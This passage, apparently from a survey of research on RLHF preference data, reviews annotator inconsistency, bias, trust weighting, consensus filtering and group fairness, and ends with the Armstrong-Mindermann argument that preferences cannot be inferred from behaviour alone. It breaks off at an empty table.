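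Extending the warm-up from 7 to 30 percent of training raised the average benchmark score from 71.0 to 73.6 and barely changed how well reversed choices were detected. This suggests that a longer warm-up does little harm when errors are scattered, but if the errors come from a shared bias, it would give the model more time to learn that bias.

Correction can still work on systematic errors if they are confined to one part of the data. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the model learned what good answers look like from the 60 percent of pairs with correct labels, and the reversed region then stood out. A preference for confident-sounding answers, such as the one Hosking and colleagues found, could appear on almost every topic, so there would be no clean region to compare against.

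Outside judges, such as the bias detector of Horter and colleagues and the committees of reward models, avoid this circularity because they don't learn from the labels they check. But those reward models also learned from preference data, and if their annotators had the same bias, the models may all agree with the biased labels.

Most tests of self-correction have used data in which the majority of labels were right. Xu and colleagues reversed at most 40 percent of the labels, and Luo and colleagues reversed at most 30 percent in their language model experiments. In Horter and colleagues' main experiments, three out of four choices on every question were wrong. A warm-up on that data would teach the model the biased answers, and the correction would then start by treating the one correct choice in four as suspect.

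## Dropping or discounting inconsistent annotators

Developers can also judge annotators by their whole record, without deciding which individual choices are wrong. They usually compare each annotator with the others, as Huang and colleagues do, but this penalises those who answer correctly on questions most people get wrong, such as the Linda problem.

Comparing each annotator's repeated judgments of the same pair avoids this. Someone who prefers A on Monday and B on Tuesday was careless or had no settled view, regardless of what other annotators chose.

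### Asking the same question twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways for a company to check an annotator. An expert can judge a sample of the same pairs, or the company can show the annotator some pairs twice. In their model, the annotator judges a share q of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The chance of the same choice both times is then:

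P(same choice twice) = ½ + ½q(1 − δ)

δ allows for careful annotators who sometimes change their minds. If δ is 0, a fully careful annotator always matches, and one who chooses at random on one pair in five matches 90 percent of the time.

An expert would find it much harder to tell these two people apart, because careful people disagree too. Suppose 70 percent of careful people prefer the same answer in a typical pair, and the expert has the same 70 percent chance of preferring it. The fully careful annotator then matches the expert 58 percent of the time, and the one who occasionally flips a coin matches 56 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of four preference datasets, a company would have to check roughly 100 to 500 choices per annotator, even if the checker knew exactly how many people prefer each answer.

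The model's weak point is its assumption that careless annotators choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer without reading will make the same choice each time a comparison is repeated, and so will look perfectly careful. Swapping the order of the two answers would expose someone who always picks the first one, but not someone who goes by length.

### Contradictory ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

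*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for contradictions in two existing datasets, both of which contain ratings on a 100-point scale rather than choices. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a text-similarity model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent).

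Some annotators contradict themselves sharply. One person in PRISM scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore its alarms. The same annotator gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

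The overall percentages are harder to interpret. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same answer. In the other 71, people scored different answers to nearly identical prompts, and the answers may have deserved different scores. The percentage also depends heavily on which pairs count as comparable. An appendix reports that 54.9 percent were inconsistent in a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, using the same similarity threshold.

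The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher compared the prompts in each pair and judged three pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was worse than the other and should have received a higher rating. For example, asking what personal details a school records about its pupils is more invasive than asking how it records grades. When people rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, the paper's framing analysis counts them as consistent, but the 35.7 percent figure counts them as inconsistent. The reported percentages imply 106 such cases, or 44 percent of the 240. (This uses the appendix's definition of consistency. The main text gives a different one, which doesn't fit the totals.)

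The three pairs of equivalent prompts are better evidence. A person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases and by more than 30 points in 17 percent. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in only 5 percent of cases for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, but in 24 percent for the reactor prompts and 22 percent for two questions about reverse-engineering an app.

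Even these may not show that people lack a stable view of harm. On average, the reactor prompt about ignoring alarms scored 15 points higher than the one about maximising power output, so the wording affected many people in the same direction. Someone who doesn't know how reactors work might read the second prompt as a request about generating more electricity. That person needs technical help to see that the two requests are the same.

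### Four types of feedback

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that contradictions have different causes and need different treatments. They took the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical, and sorted them into four types:

| Type | Example | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but has to give a score | The reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or count it less |
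| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot, based on whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask more carefully and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the person misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | An answer that only repeats the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
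| Genuine preference: the person has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it, using methods that allow for different values |

These proportions describe only the contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so the 44 cases could be a large or small share of all repeats.

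The classification also relies on Ghafouri and colleagues' judgment of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them. But an annotator might rate a greeting 50 one day because it is ordinary and 100 another day because nothing is wrong with it. That would be a problem with the scale, and a clearer scale would fix it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what people were thinking and that others might sort some cases differently.

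Annotators who use a rating scale inconsistently may still make consistent choices. Someone who scores two answers 40 and 60 on one day and 70 and 90 on the next prefers the same answer both times, so a reward model trained on choices would be unaffected.

The four types describe pieces of feedback, not people. The same annotator can have no view about a greeting and a firm one about politics, so dropping all of that person's feedback would remove the judgments based on a firm view along with those based on none.

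### What changed without the inconsistent annotators

To test the effect of dropping people, Ghafouri and colleagues switched to a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by topic, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a topic. They then divided this by the variance of equally large random samples of the same person's ratings:

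inconsistency ratio = variance within the topic / average variance of random samples

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a topic as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues averaged each annotator's ratio over topics and split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more permissive rather than averaging out.

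The measure could produce this pattern because prompts on the same topic differ in harmfulness by design. Li and colleagues generated eleven versions of each original prompt, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and selected prompts from across that range. Suppose two annotators each rate ten prompts about child safety, five of which ask for something dangerous, and ten about everyday subjects. A strict annotator who gives 100 to every child-safety prompt and 0 to everything else has an inconsistency ratio of 0. A selective annotator who gives 100 to the five dangerous prompts and 0 to the rest has a ratio of about 1.4. Both follow a clear rule, and the selective annotator arguably judges better, but only the strict one looks consistent. The strict annotator also has the higher average rating, 50 against 25.

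Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels. They repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. According to their appendix, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 percent) when they drew only from the consistent half, and on another 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, so the reported 18.6 percent probably combines the two counts.

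The abstract's claim that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points also seems too high. The gap between the two halves is 13.2 points, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about half of that, or 6.6 points.

Dropping any set of annotators would change some verdicts. If 55 percent of a group call a prompt harmful, a random panel of five will disagree with that majority 41 percent of the time. Repeating the draws reduces this noise, but comparing the results with those from dropping a random half of the annotators would show how much of the change comes from inconsistency. Close calls are also unusually common in PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64 percent of the prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels.

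Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether 14 demographic, psychological and behavioral traits, including age, education, politics and experience of online abuse, could predict which annotators would be inconsistent. None was a statistically significant predictor. The annotators also didn't divide into a careful group and a careless one. Once the model accounted for topic, a person's general tendency explained only about a quarter of the remaining variation in the ratio. So an annotator who is inconsistent overall may be consistent on a particular topic, and a single score wouldn't show this.

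None of these analyses involved training a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting would improve one. The appendix they cite on this point contains only the comparisons of average ratings and the panel simulation. They suggest multiplying each annotator's loss by a reliability score, and estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation project.

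### Consistent mistakes

Self-consistency is a poor measure of accuracy when annotators are biased, because a cognitive bias is a predictable error that tends to recur when the question is repeated. Someone who rates every prompt 100 never contradicts an earlier rating. In the Linda problem, an annotator who always judges by resemblance will pick the wrong statement every time, while one who wavers between intuition and logic will sometimes pick the right one. Weighting by self-consistency gives the first annotator full weight and the second less, even though the second is right more often.

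Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient. In their example, one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be perfectly consistent, and repeated questions won't reveal that they are judging different things, though interviews about how annotators understand the criteria might.

### Trust that can be negative

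Some annotators may be consistent but reversed, for example because they misread the instructions. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, propose using their feedback instead of discarding it. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a trust value for each annotator together with the reward model. In effect, it gives annotator k a personal rationality parameter that can be positive, zero or negative:

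P(annotator k prefers A to B) = logistic(βₖ(r(A) − r(B)))

If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, an annotator with β = −1 picks A only 12 percent of the time, while one with β = 1 picks A 88 percent of the time. Their choices are equally informative, as long as training accounts for the sign of β.

Training raises an annotator's trust value, β, when their choices agree with the current reward model and lowers it when they conflict. Flipping the sign of every reward and every β would fit the data equally well (Luo and colleagues' method has a similar ambiguity), so the choices alone aren't enough to tell which annotators are reversed. TriTrust-PBRL therefore starts with every reward at zero and equal trust in every annotator, so that the reward model first learns what most annotators prefer and the trust values diverge afterwards.

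This method works when reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones. It learned the right preferences in all 200 runs with three reliable simulated annotators and one reversed, but never with one reliable and three reversed. Across mixtures of ten annotators, it succeeded about 99 percent of the time when most were reliable. However, when training began with large random rewards, the success rate with three reliable annotators and one reversed fell to 36 percent.

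Hosseini and colleagues then added the method to PEBBLE, the algorithm that Daniels-Koch and Freedman used, and tested it on simulated control tasks with one reversed teacher out of four. On Sweep-Into, a robot-arm task, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for training on the true reward. A method that looks for individual choices that seem wrong succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and ordinary PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero. The differences were smaller when the fourth teacher answered at random instead.

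A reversed teacher can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, two reliable and three random teachers led to an average reward of 263. Replacing one random teacher with a reversed one raised the average to 533. A filter that removes reversed teachers could therefore discard useful feedback, although each average comes from five runs and the advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

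Real annotators are rarely wrong about everything. When the reversed annotator in the simulations reversed only a quarter or half of their answers, the learned trust was near zero or slightly positive. Someone who falls for the Linda problem but judges most other answers well would keep a positive β, and their vote for the wrong statement would still count in that statement's favor. Hosseini and colleagues also warn against reversing the choices of people who simply hold minority values.

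### Reliability that changes during the work

A single score also can't reflect changes in an annotator's reliability during the day. Suppose an annotator judges every pair carefully in the morning but chooses at random on 40 percent of pairs in the afternoon. If both halves of the day contain equally many pairs, 20 percent of the day's choices are random. A weight based on that average gives the morning's choices too little influence and the afternoon's too much.

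*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that annotators under prolonged stress come to favor answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation, especially when the prompt is about distress. This change in preferences would be harder to detect, because an annotator who is under strain for both copies of a repeated pair may choose the same answer each time.

Comparing annotators with each other may not reveal the problem either, because colleagues often share working conditions. In one of the paper's illustrative calculations, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

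The paper proposes ways to test for these shifts but doesn't measure them. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it notes little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. The most direct test would follow individual annotators to see whether their preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing material, but this would require records that AI companies keep private.

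The planned pilot study would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model, to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It uses no annotators, and even a positive result wouldn't show that annotators' state had caused that style.

A company with annotator IDs and timestamps could look for changes directly. The paper suggests checking whether preferences drift within a working session, after accounting for the topics of the prompts. To help detect drift, the company could repeat some pairs after 20 or 30 other items and others at the end of the shift. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the shorter gap enough to prevent people from remembering their earlier rating. If contradictions were much more common across the longer gap, the company would have reason to score each part of the shift separately.

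## Dropping the cases on which raters disagree, and who loses by it

Developers often treat disagreement between annotators as a sign of bad data, and the simplest remedy is to train only on cases where everyone agrees. That removes careless votes, but also questions on which careful people want different things. A group that dissents more often loses more of its influence on the reward model.

### Five ways to handle a split vote

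Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, compared this remedy with four alternatives. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to prompts about gender. An uncensored language model had written the answers, sometimes after being told to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants rated toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-answer pairs.

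Ratings differed on about 85 percent of the pairs, counting even differences as small as "agree" versus "strongly agree". With five options and three people, some variation is likely even when everyone holds a similar view.

The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven open language models on each version. They used DPO, so there was no separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. The last column shows how far that score fell from its level before training.

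| Treatment of the ratings | Labels left | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each pair and round | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| Keep one rater per pair | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Keep only pairs with full agreement | About 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping only the pairs on which all raters agreed gave the worst results by far, but it also left only about 260 pairs to train on (estimated from the 85 percent disagreement rate). Ali and colleagues equalised the number of ratings when they compared groups of annotators, but they did not equalise the amount of data in this experiment. Training on 260 pairs picked at random would have shown how much of the shortfall comes from the small dataset. Without that comparison, the result doesn't show that unanimous pairs are worse data than disputed ones.

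The amount of data can't easily explain the rest of the table. With a third as many labels, averaging did almost as well as keeping everything, and it clearly beat majority vote, which used the same number. But DPO needs pairs of higher-rated and lower-rated answers, and Ali and colleagues don't report how many such pairs each version produced.

Majority vote probably did badly because there was often no majority. If three people answer "disagree", "neutral" and "strongly agree", the rule picks one of those labels at random, which is the same as keeping one rater. That would explain why the two methods finished so close together. The average of the same three ratings is "neutral", which at least reflects all three.

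This advantage of averaging disappears when annotators choose between two answers, as they usually do in RLHF, because rounding the average of a two-way vote gives the majority's choice. Training on every choice still differs from training on a single majority label, because the dissenting choices limit how far the reward gap between the two answers grows.

Ali and colleagues conclude that majority vote and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives. That may be true, but this experiment measured toxicity. They did not ask women and men, or Black and White participants, to judge the answers of the five differently trained models, so the experiment doesn't show which group lost out.

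### How a rule that ignores groups can remove one group's view

Groups judged the same answers differently. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages refer to odds, so the differences in the share of raters are smaller. If 50 out of 100 women call an answer toxic, 18 percent lower odds mean that about 45 out of 100 men do. If 50 out of 100 White participants call an answer emotionally aware, 44 percent higher odds mean that about 59 out of 100 Black participants do.

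People within each group also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group that Ali and colleagues compared. Most of the cases a disagreement filter removes would therefore reflect ordinary differences between individuals.

Small differences between groups can still affect a trained model. In another experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Ali and colleagues call these improvements, but the scores came from GPT-4o-mini, and its scores for emotional awareness may match one group's judgments more closely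 than another's.

A filter could favor one group even without data on who belongs to it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 annotators choose between answer A, which is direct, and answer B, which first acknowledges the user's feelings.

| Group | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (800 people) | 600 | 200 |
| Smaller group (200 people) | 40 | 160 |
| Total | 640 | 360 |

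A developer considers choices of B unusual and deletes half of them at random. The larger group loses 100 of its 800 choices (12.5 percent), while the smaller group loses 80 of its 200 (40 percent). At β = 1, the reward gap in favor of A grows from 0.58 to 1.27.

A was also ahead before the filter. A single reward model can't rank A first for some users and B first for others unless it takes information about them as input, so keeping all the data wouldn't have given the smaller group the answer it prefers. Filtering matters most when the larger group is divided. Suppose its members split 416 to 384 in favor of A, while the smaller group still prefers B by 160 to 40. B then wins by 544 to 456. If the developer has already removed the smaller group's annotators for disagreeing too often on other prompts, A wins by 416 to 384.

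A filter on a scenario-level score would delete all 1,000 choices, and so the same proportion of each group's. That is more even-handed in one sense, but if the groups differ only on this kind of prompt, the reward model never learns that they differ. It would score A and B based on what it learned from other prompts, where the larger group also supplied most of the choices. A response-level score would keep the topic in the data, but could thin out the smaller group's choices if the bias detector scores B as more suspect than A.

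None of the studies discussed here compares scenario-level with response-level scoring on fairness. Horter and colleagues couldn't have made this comparison with their data, because their simulated annotators don't belong to groups. A proper comparison would need real annotators with known backgrounds. Researchers could remove the same number of choices with each kind of score, train a reward model on each remaining set, and check how well each model predicts new choices by members of each group.

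### Filters that catch dissenters instead of spammers

The evidence on annotator-level filters is better. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested them on two datasets in which the original researchers had identified spammers, people who did not do the task properly. In one dataset, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers, answered a survey about their work.

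The researchers tried three ways of scoring annotators. Cohen's kappa measures how often an annotator agrees with each of the others, after allowing for chance. CrowdTruth also measures agreement but penalises dissent less on ambiguous items. MACE assumes that each item has one true label, and estimates how often each annotator gives that label and which labels they give otherwise. The researchers then removed varying numbers of the lowest-scoring annotators.

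The filters worked best when they removed only 2 to 4 percent of annotators. At that level, kappa and MACE classified annotators in the harmful-language data slightly better than a rule that treats everyone as genuine. No filter beat that rule on the survey. Removing more than about 5 percent moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators, and the filters generally reduced the variety of opinion in the data.

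The reason is that the methods are designed to detect behavior that real spammers don't usually show. Most real spammers gave ratings that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks the most common option agrees with others more often than a careful rater with an unusual opinion does. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated spammers who clicked at random, all three methods found them easily. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets, and MACE succeeded on only one.

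Fleisig and colleagues did not check whether the dissenters came disproportionately from particular groups, and they did not train a reward model. They also note that the list of spammers may contain mistakes. Still, given their results, discarding the 10 or 20 percent of annotators who agree least with the others is risky. Filtering on self-contradiction may pose less risk to particular groups, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits barely predicted it.

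### When more than one answer is acceptable

A split vote can also mean that both answers are good. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. If annotators have to choose between answers that give these two dates, some will pick each, and the dissenting votes will look like errors.

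Chua and colleagues avoided this by letting people accept as many answers as they liked. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work, with three answers and three judges for each prompt. On 85 of the prompts, or 79 percent, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more judges. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others.

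Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65 percent. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, close to the 79 percent observed. So the figure mainly shows that people are often happy with more than one answer, and doesn't show that the answers appealed to different cultural perspectives.

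The participants' written reasons are more informative. One prompt concerned the use of Bahasa Melayu, the national language, in a private company. All three judges accepted an answer with practical advice about corporate life. Two also accepted another answer because it explained the tension between national identity and the norms of private business. The two answers have different merits, and a user might want either.

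A reward model gives every answer a score, so if annotators split evenly between two good answers, it scores them about equally, which is correct. This balance is lost if a filter deletes the pair, or if reinforcement learning turns a small lead in score into a near-total preference for one answer. Weighting pairs by agreement, as Huang and colleagues do, would also give such a pair less influence, although the even vote accurately reflects what people like.

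Annotators can only choose from the answers they see, which may already exclude what some of them want. No way of processing the votes can recover a preference for an answer that annotators were not shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models.

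### Group differences in finished reward models

Reward models match some groups' opinions more closely than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' preferences with the social, economic and political opinions of different groups. How closely a reward model matched people's opinions depended mainly on the model, but the groups it matched best tended to be the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions.

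*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) tested eight leading reward models and found that all gave significantly different average scores to different demographic groups. The best-performing models tended to be fairer, but even Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, one of the two fairest, scored 24 of 28 pairs of groups differently. A higher average for one group could partly reflect different prompts, because reward models learn only the gap between answers to the same prompt.

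Neither study varied how developers filtered the training data, so the differences could have other causes, such as who the annotators were or what the underlying language model had already learned.

Developers could train several reward models instead of removing disagreement. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested this with 60 simulated annotators. One third preferred short answers, one third detailed ones and one third technical, formal ones. Their method, Preference-Aware RLHF, grouped the annotators' feedback by similarity, without using data on who belonged to which group, and fitted a separate reward model to each cluster.

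| Group, as labelled in the paper | One reward model (%) | Separate reward models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 41.2 | 68.8 |
| Majority | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| Minority | 40.3 | 73.1 |
| Overall | 46.9 | 67.9 |

The percentages show how often the reward model predicted an annotator's choice. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The group whose choices were predicted most accurately with one reward model was predicted least accurately with three, although accuracy for that group also rose.

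Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the original difference to a majority dominating the training data, but they assigned 20 annotators to each group, so there was no majority. Something else must have favored one group, perhaps the particular prompts or the way their very simple reward model represented the answers. The single model also did slightly worse than a coin toss overall, so it was an easy baseline to beat.

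The gain in overall accuracy is large enough to take seriously, but the narrowing of the difference between groups is not. The test set contained a quarter of the annotators, so of the 971 comparisons, only about 80 per group were in the test set. A difference between two groups therefore has a standard error of about 8 points, more than the 6.3-point improvement. The experiment also did not use the reward models to train a language model. A real chatbot would have to work out which reward model suits a particular user, and the clusters only partly matched the true groups, even though the three groups had such distinct tastes.

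Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, keep a single reward model and change its loss. One version calculates, for each group, the average probability that the reward model assigns to the answer people preferred. Training then penalises differences between groups:

loss = ordinary loss + penalty × (difference between groups beyond the permitted amount)

The size of the penalty adjusts during training. The groups can be defined by who the user is or whom the prompt is about, so they may not correspond to groups of annotators. On census data about employment, this version reduced the difference from 0.037 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed about the same. This experiment tested the mathematics on an ordinary prediction task, but Choi and colleagues also report less demographic bias in several language models.

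They argue that filtering can't guarantee a fair reward model, because balanced data doesn't necessarily produce a balanced model. Filtering could also weaken their guarantee, which depends on the size of the smallest group. One part of the margin of error shrinks with the square root of that size, so deleting three quarters of that group's data would double that part.

### Separating mistakes from differences of opinion

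Some disagreement is error, so keeping all of it leaves mistakes in the training data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, flagged 39 percent of the 321,600 choices in HH-RLHF as potentially wrong. Some of these may not be mistakes, because the tool can also flag a sincere but unusual preference.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) suggest looking at the task first. If annotators count how often a name appears in a document, one answer is right and any other is a mistake. If they describe an ambiguous image, instructions can settle most cases, but some reasonable disagreement will remain. If they judge whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so disagreement is part of what the researchers should measure. Kraus and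 Kroll stress that annotators make errors even on this last kind of task, because they get tired and misread instructions.

Choices between chatbot answers often mix these tasks. One answer to a medical question may give the right dose in a cold tone, while another is kind but gives the wrong dose. An annotator who picks the kind answer may have missed the error, or noticed it and cared more about tone. Asking about accuracy and tone separately would help distinguish these cases.

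Another check is to clarify the instructions in a small pilot study and see whether the disagreement goes away. If it does, the instructions probably caused it. But strict rules can also produce agreement by preventing people from using their judgment. Kraus and Kroll recount a study of television violence whose detailed coding rules led to high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

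If annotators' backgrounds are known, researchers can check whether dissent follows a pattern. Random carelessness shouldn't make members of one group disagree with everyone else in the same direction, on the same items. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, built a statistical model on this idea. It resembles MACE, but it allows each group to have its own true label for an item. If q is the share of items that an annotator judges properly, then:

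P(annotator gives label L) = q × (1 if L is the group's label, otherwise 0) + (1 − q) × P(annotator gives L when careless)

Someone who agrees with their own group can therefore get a high q while disagreeing with most other annotators. In simulations where 20 percent of annotators belonged to a minority, standard methods gave the wrong label for the minority more often as the groups disagreed on more items. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

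Small groups remain a problem. If a group makes up 10 percent of the annotators and five people label each item, 59 percent of items will have no label from that group. In the simulations, a group with 30 percent of the annotators needed five labels per item for 92 percent accuracy, while one with 10 percent needed more than fifteen. Recruiting more people from the small group would be cheaper than collecting extra labels from everyone.

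Ivey and colleagues also tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted the spread of opinion within each group better than those trained on the individual ratings, and even majority vote often helped. This seems to conflict with Ali and colleagues' finding that keeping every rating works best, although the classifier trained on individual ratings also had a different design. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. Ivey and colleagues found that many of the offensiveness items were highly subjective but did not divide people by age, race, gender or education.

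Agreement within a group doesn't prove that its members are right. If most of them made the same mistake, as on the Linda question, NUTMEG would probably treat the wrong answer as the group's true label.

Evidence other than the opinion itself is a safer guide to carelessness. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using test questions with known answers and the time people spend on the task. Before their experiments began, Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of the people they had recruited for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes, or giving an answer the same rating on all five qualities. Even the version that "kept every rating" therefore used only ratings from the people who remained. Its success supports keeping disagreement among people who appear to have done the task properly, but it doesn't show that all disagreement is useful.

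## Whether bias can be told apart from preference

A dataset can contain the same record whether an annotator's choice reflects a preference or a bias. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for comments on a short story, and one candidate answer lists the story's faults bluntly while the other mentions them gently after some praise. An annotator who picks the gentle answer may think gentle comments are better, or may think blunt comments are more useful but have been swayed by the praise.

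Any method that discounts or reverses a choice because of bias assumes that the annotator has a true preference that the choice may not reflect. Horter and colleagues state this assumption openly, and aim to learn what people would choose without the bias. Nobody can observe that directly, so developers have to infer it from people's actual choices and a theory of how people make mistakes.

### Opposite preferences, identical choices

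In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a choice depends only on β multiplied by the reward gap. If β can be negative, as in Hosseini and colleagues' method, two annotators who want opposite things can look the same:

| What the annotator wants | Reward of the gentle answer minus the blunt one | β | Chance of picking the gentle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle comments | +2 | 1 | 88% |
| Blunt comments | −2 | −1 | 88% |

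Two annotators with opposite preferences can make the same choice because their beliefs differ, even if neither reliably picks the opposite of what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of Alice, a poker player who holds a full house. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently, but only one of the 990 hands he could have would beat hers. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one winning hand. Calling makes sense in both cases because her aim and her expectation about who will win are both reversed.

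Watching Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards would help. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that when we interpret what people do, we already make many assumptions about how their actions relate to their wishes.

Their general result describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the person's wishes into behavior, including all the biases. If π is the behavior, then:

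p(R) = π

For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior when given that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behavior. More data doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

Scientists also have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Take the explanation we would consider correct, with planner p and reward function R. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function and then does what p would do. Then:

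(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The two reversals cancel out and add almost nothing to the length of the program. The theory that someone wants R is therefore about as simple as the theory that they want its exact opposite.

Some useless explanations of a person's behavior are as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. Under the second explanation, an annotator who picks the wrong statement in the Linda problem wanted to pick it, so there is no bias to correct.

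The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of human preferences is more complicated than the useless ones. They mention an anchoring experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Recovering what someone would otherwise have paid therefore requires knowing how strong the effect is for that product and person, not just that anchoring exists.

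People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they can do this because they share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People can't get these assumptions from observation alone.

### Where each method gets its assumption

Methods for handling biased feedback need a normative assumption too, although their designers don't always state it.

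| Source | What it takes for granted | Where it is defensible | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
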